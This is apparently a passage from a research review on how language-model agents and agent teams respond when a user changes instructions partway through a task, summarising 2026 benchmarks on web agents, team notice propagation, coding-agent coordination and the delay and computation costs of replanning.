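Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test with newer models. The closest substitute is *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a different set of 181 web tasks. Each model again worked as a single agent. The user changed the request when the agent reached a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results. Some changes were conditional. In one, the user would accept overnight flights only if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

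The models met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks. These tasks differ too much from the earlier ones for the figures to show whether newer models handle interruptions better.

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison that the earlier study lacked. On 30 tasks, they gave each model all the requirements at the start in one run and revealed them gradually in another. Gradual delivery improved the score in 32% of the pairs of runs, worsened it in 28% and left it unchanged in 40%. With gradual delivery, Claude did worse on both sets of tasks, while GPT and Qwen did better on both. The agents also took about six more steps on average. On these tasks, changes during the work added steps more consistently than they lowered scores. All the changes added requirements, so the comparison leaves out the harder case in which a new instruction contradicts an old one.

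An immediate reaction to a change was also a poor predictor of whether agents met the new requirements. A language model acting as judge found that agents adjusted their behaviour appropriately after about two-thirds of the changes. When they did, they met only 59% to 72% of the new requirements, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 70% when they did not adjust at once.

Agents struggle with changed instructions partly because the old request remains in the text the model reads. Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Combining all the instructions into a single up-to-date request raised the average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and reduced the steps from 50 to 45. Restarting the browser lowered the score to 0.586 because the agent lost useful work. In a separate study, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the user changed the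 request before the agent began to act. A similar remedy, keeping an explicit record of the requirements still in force, raised scores from 0.367 to 0.467.

This fault resembles cross-contamination in that one instruction worsens performance under another, but it doesn't involve mixing value estimates. The interference comes at least partly from the text, so a designer can reduce it by editing the text, without retraining the model.

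### Teams that receive a changed instruction

There seems to be no published test in which a person changes the instructions of a team of frontier language models partway through a task. The closest is a simulation in *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026). Three agents are repairing a water network when an authorised notice changes their task to delivering bottled water, while some other duties stay in force. Only one agent receives the notice, and the others learn of it only if that agent passes it on.

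When a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, controlled all three agents, the team failed in all three runs with a changed objective. The agent that received the notice of the change never adopted the new goal, and no agent delivered any water. The team also failed in all three runs without a change, but it completed 15 of the 18 required tasks in those runs, compared with 9 of 18 after the change. The model could acknowledge a notice, adopt it or pass it on when told to do only one of these. When told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times.

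Teams of language-model agents also fail when their instructions stay the same, so it is hard to attribute a failure after a change to the new instruction alone. Stronger models have trouble working as teams too. In *AgentWorld*, a 2026 benchmark of language-model collaboration, the best of four frontier models completed 52% of tasks, and less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to the result. Any test of changed instructions therefore needs a comparison in which the same team keeps its original objective.

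In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues teamed one language-model agent with two scripted agents, and a program removed pointless options from the model's choices. This team completed the new objective in one of four settings. It succeeded in all four when the program also withheld ordinary work until the model had sent the notice to both teammates. With a general reminder to coordinate instead of this rule, the team failed in all four. Four settings are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, and the experiment doesn't show how three language models would behave together.

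Tests of coding agents also suggest that teammates need specific information. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent changed part of a program that another agent's code relied on. The second agent always used the outdated version when it was told nothing or warned only that something might change. When given a concrete plan, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5-Codex succeeded every time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time.

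In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) found that a message describing the change rescued 82% of runs on tasks they built to produce such clashes. Only one clash occurred in 834 runs on pairs of real code changes. In both studies the change came from another agent, so neither shows how a team would treat an order from a person.

An instruction can also get lost between agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fault in which the software added the user's message to the conversation only after one agent had handed over to another. The second agent never saw the message and had nothing to do. A team's low compliance rate may therefore occur because agents did not receive instructions, rather than because they gave them low priority.

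### Delay, computation and coordination

A trained policy that takes the instruction as an input can respond at its next decision. The translator in LCDSP, the football system, needed less than a tenth of a second to turn a sentence into style parameters, whereas HLA took about a second to choose a new macro-action. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models and tasks. A one-second delay can be long enough for a soup to burn in a cooking game, though it matters little to someone booking a flight.

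For the web agents, an addition mainly increased the amount of text the models generated, which is a rough measure of computation. The text grew by between 3% for Mistral and 44% for Haiku, while the average number of actions changed by at most one. Revisions and retractions usually reduced the amount of text. Opus generated 28% less after either than when it kept working on the original request. A correction can therefore reduce computation if it stops an agent from pursuing something the user doesn't want.

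How often the agent replans also affects how much its task score suffers. Goel and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, using changes in partners' behaviour rather than new instructions. In one setting, an agent that replanned only when its partner's actions contradicted its expectations replanned twice per game and averaged 1,533 points. Agents that replanned at fixed intervals, after certain events or on the advice of another language model did so 43 to 169 times and scored 1,480 to 1,510. A spoken instruction should be easier to handle, since the agent doesn't have to infer that something has changed.

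The computer running the language model also has to stop obsolete work. Otherwise, a command generated under the old instruction may still reach the website or robot after the person has given a new one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, built a system that first blocks the old plan's output and then reuses any finished computation that is still valid. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no obsolete output got through.

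When agents work in a team, telling each other about new instructions takes time away from the task. Kim and colleagues measured this with scripted agents that could each take one action per time step. Acknowledging a notice, adopting it and telling a teammate each took one step. Agents following a set of rules that included redundant messages completed 24 of 36 scenarios when they had 18 steps, and 34 when they had 36 steps. With a more efficient set of rules, in which the first agent told everyone before doing anything else, they completed 35 in 18 steps.

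Even with good rules, agents can have little time left for the new work. In one of the successful runs with a language-model agent, the first agent received the notice at step 6 and the last at step 12, when only six steps remained. Lin and colleagues' kitchen agents avoid this delay because the program gives them all the new instruction context at once. A designer could also notify every language-model agent at once, if all of them can be reached.
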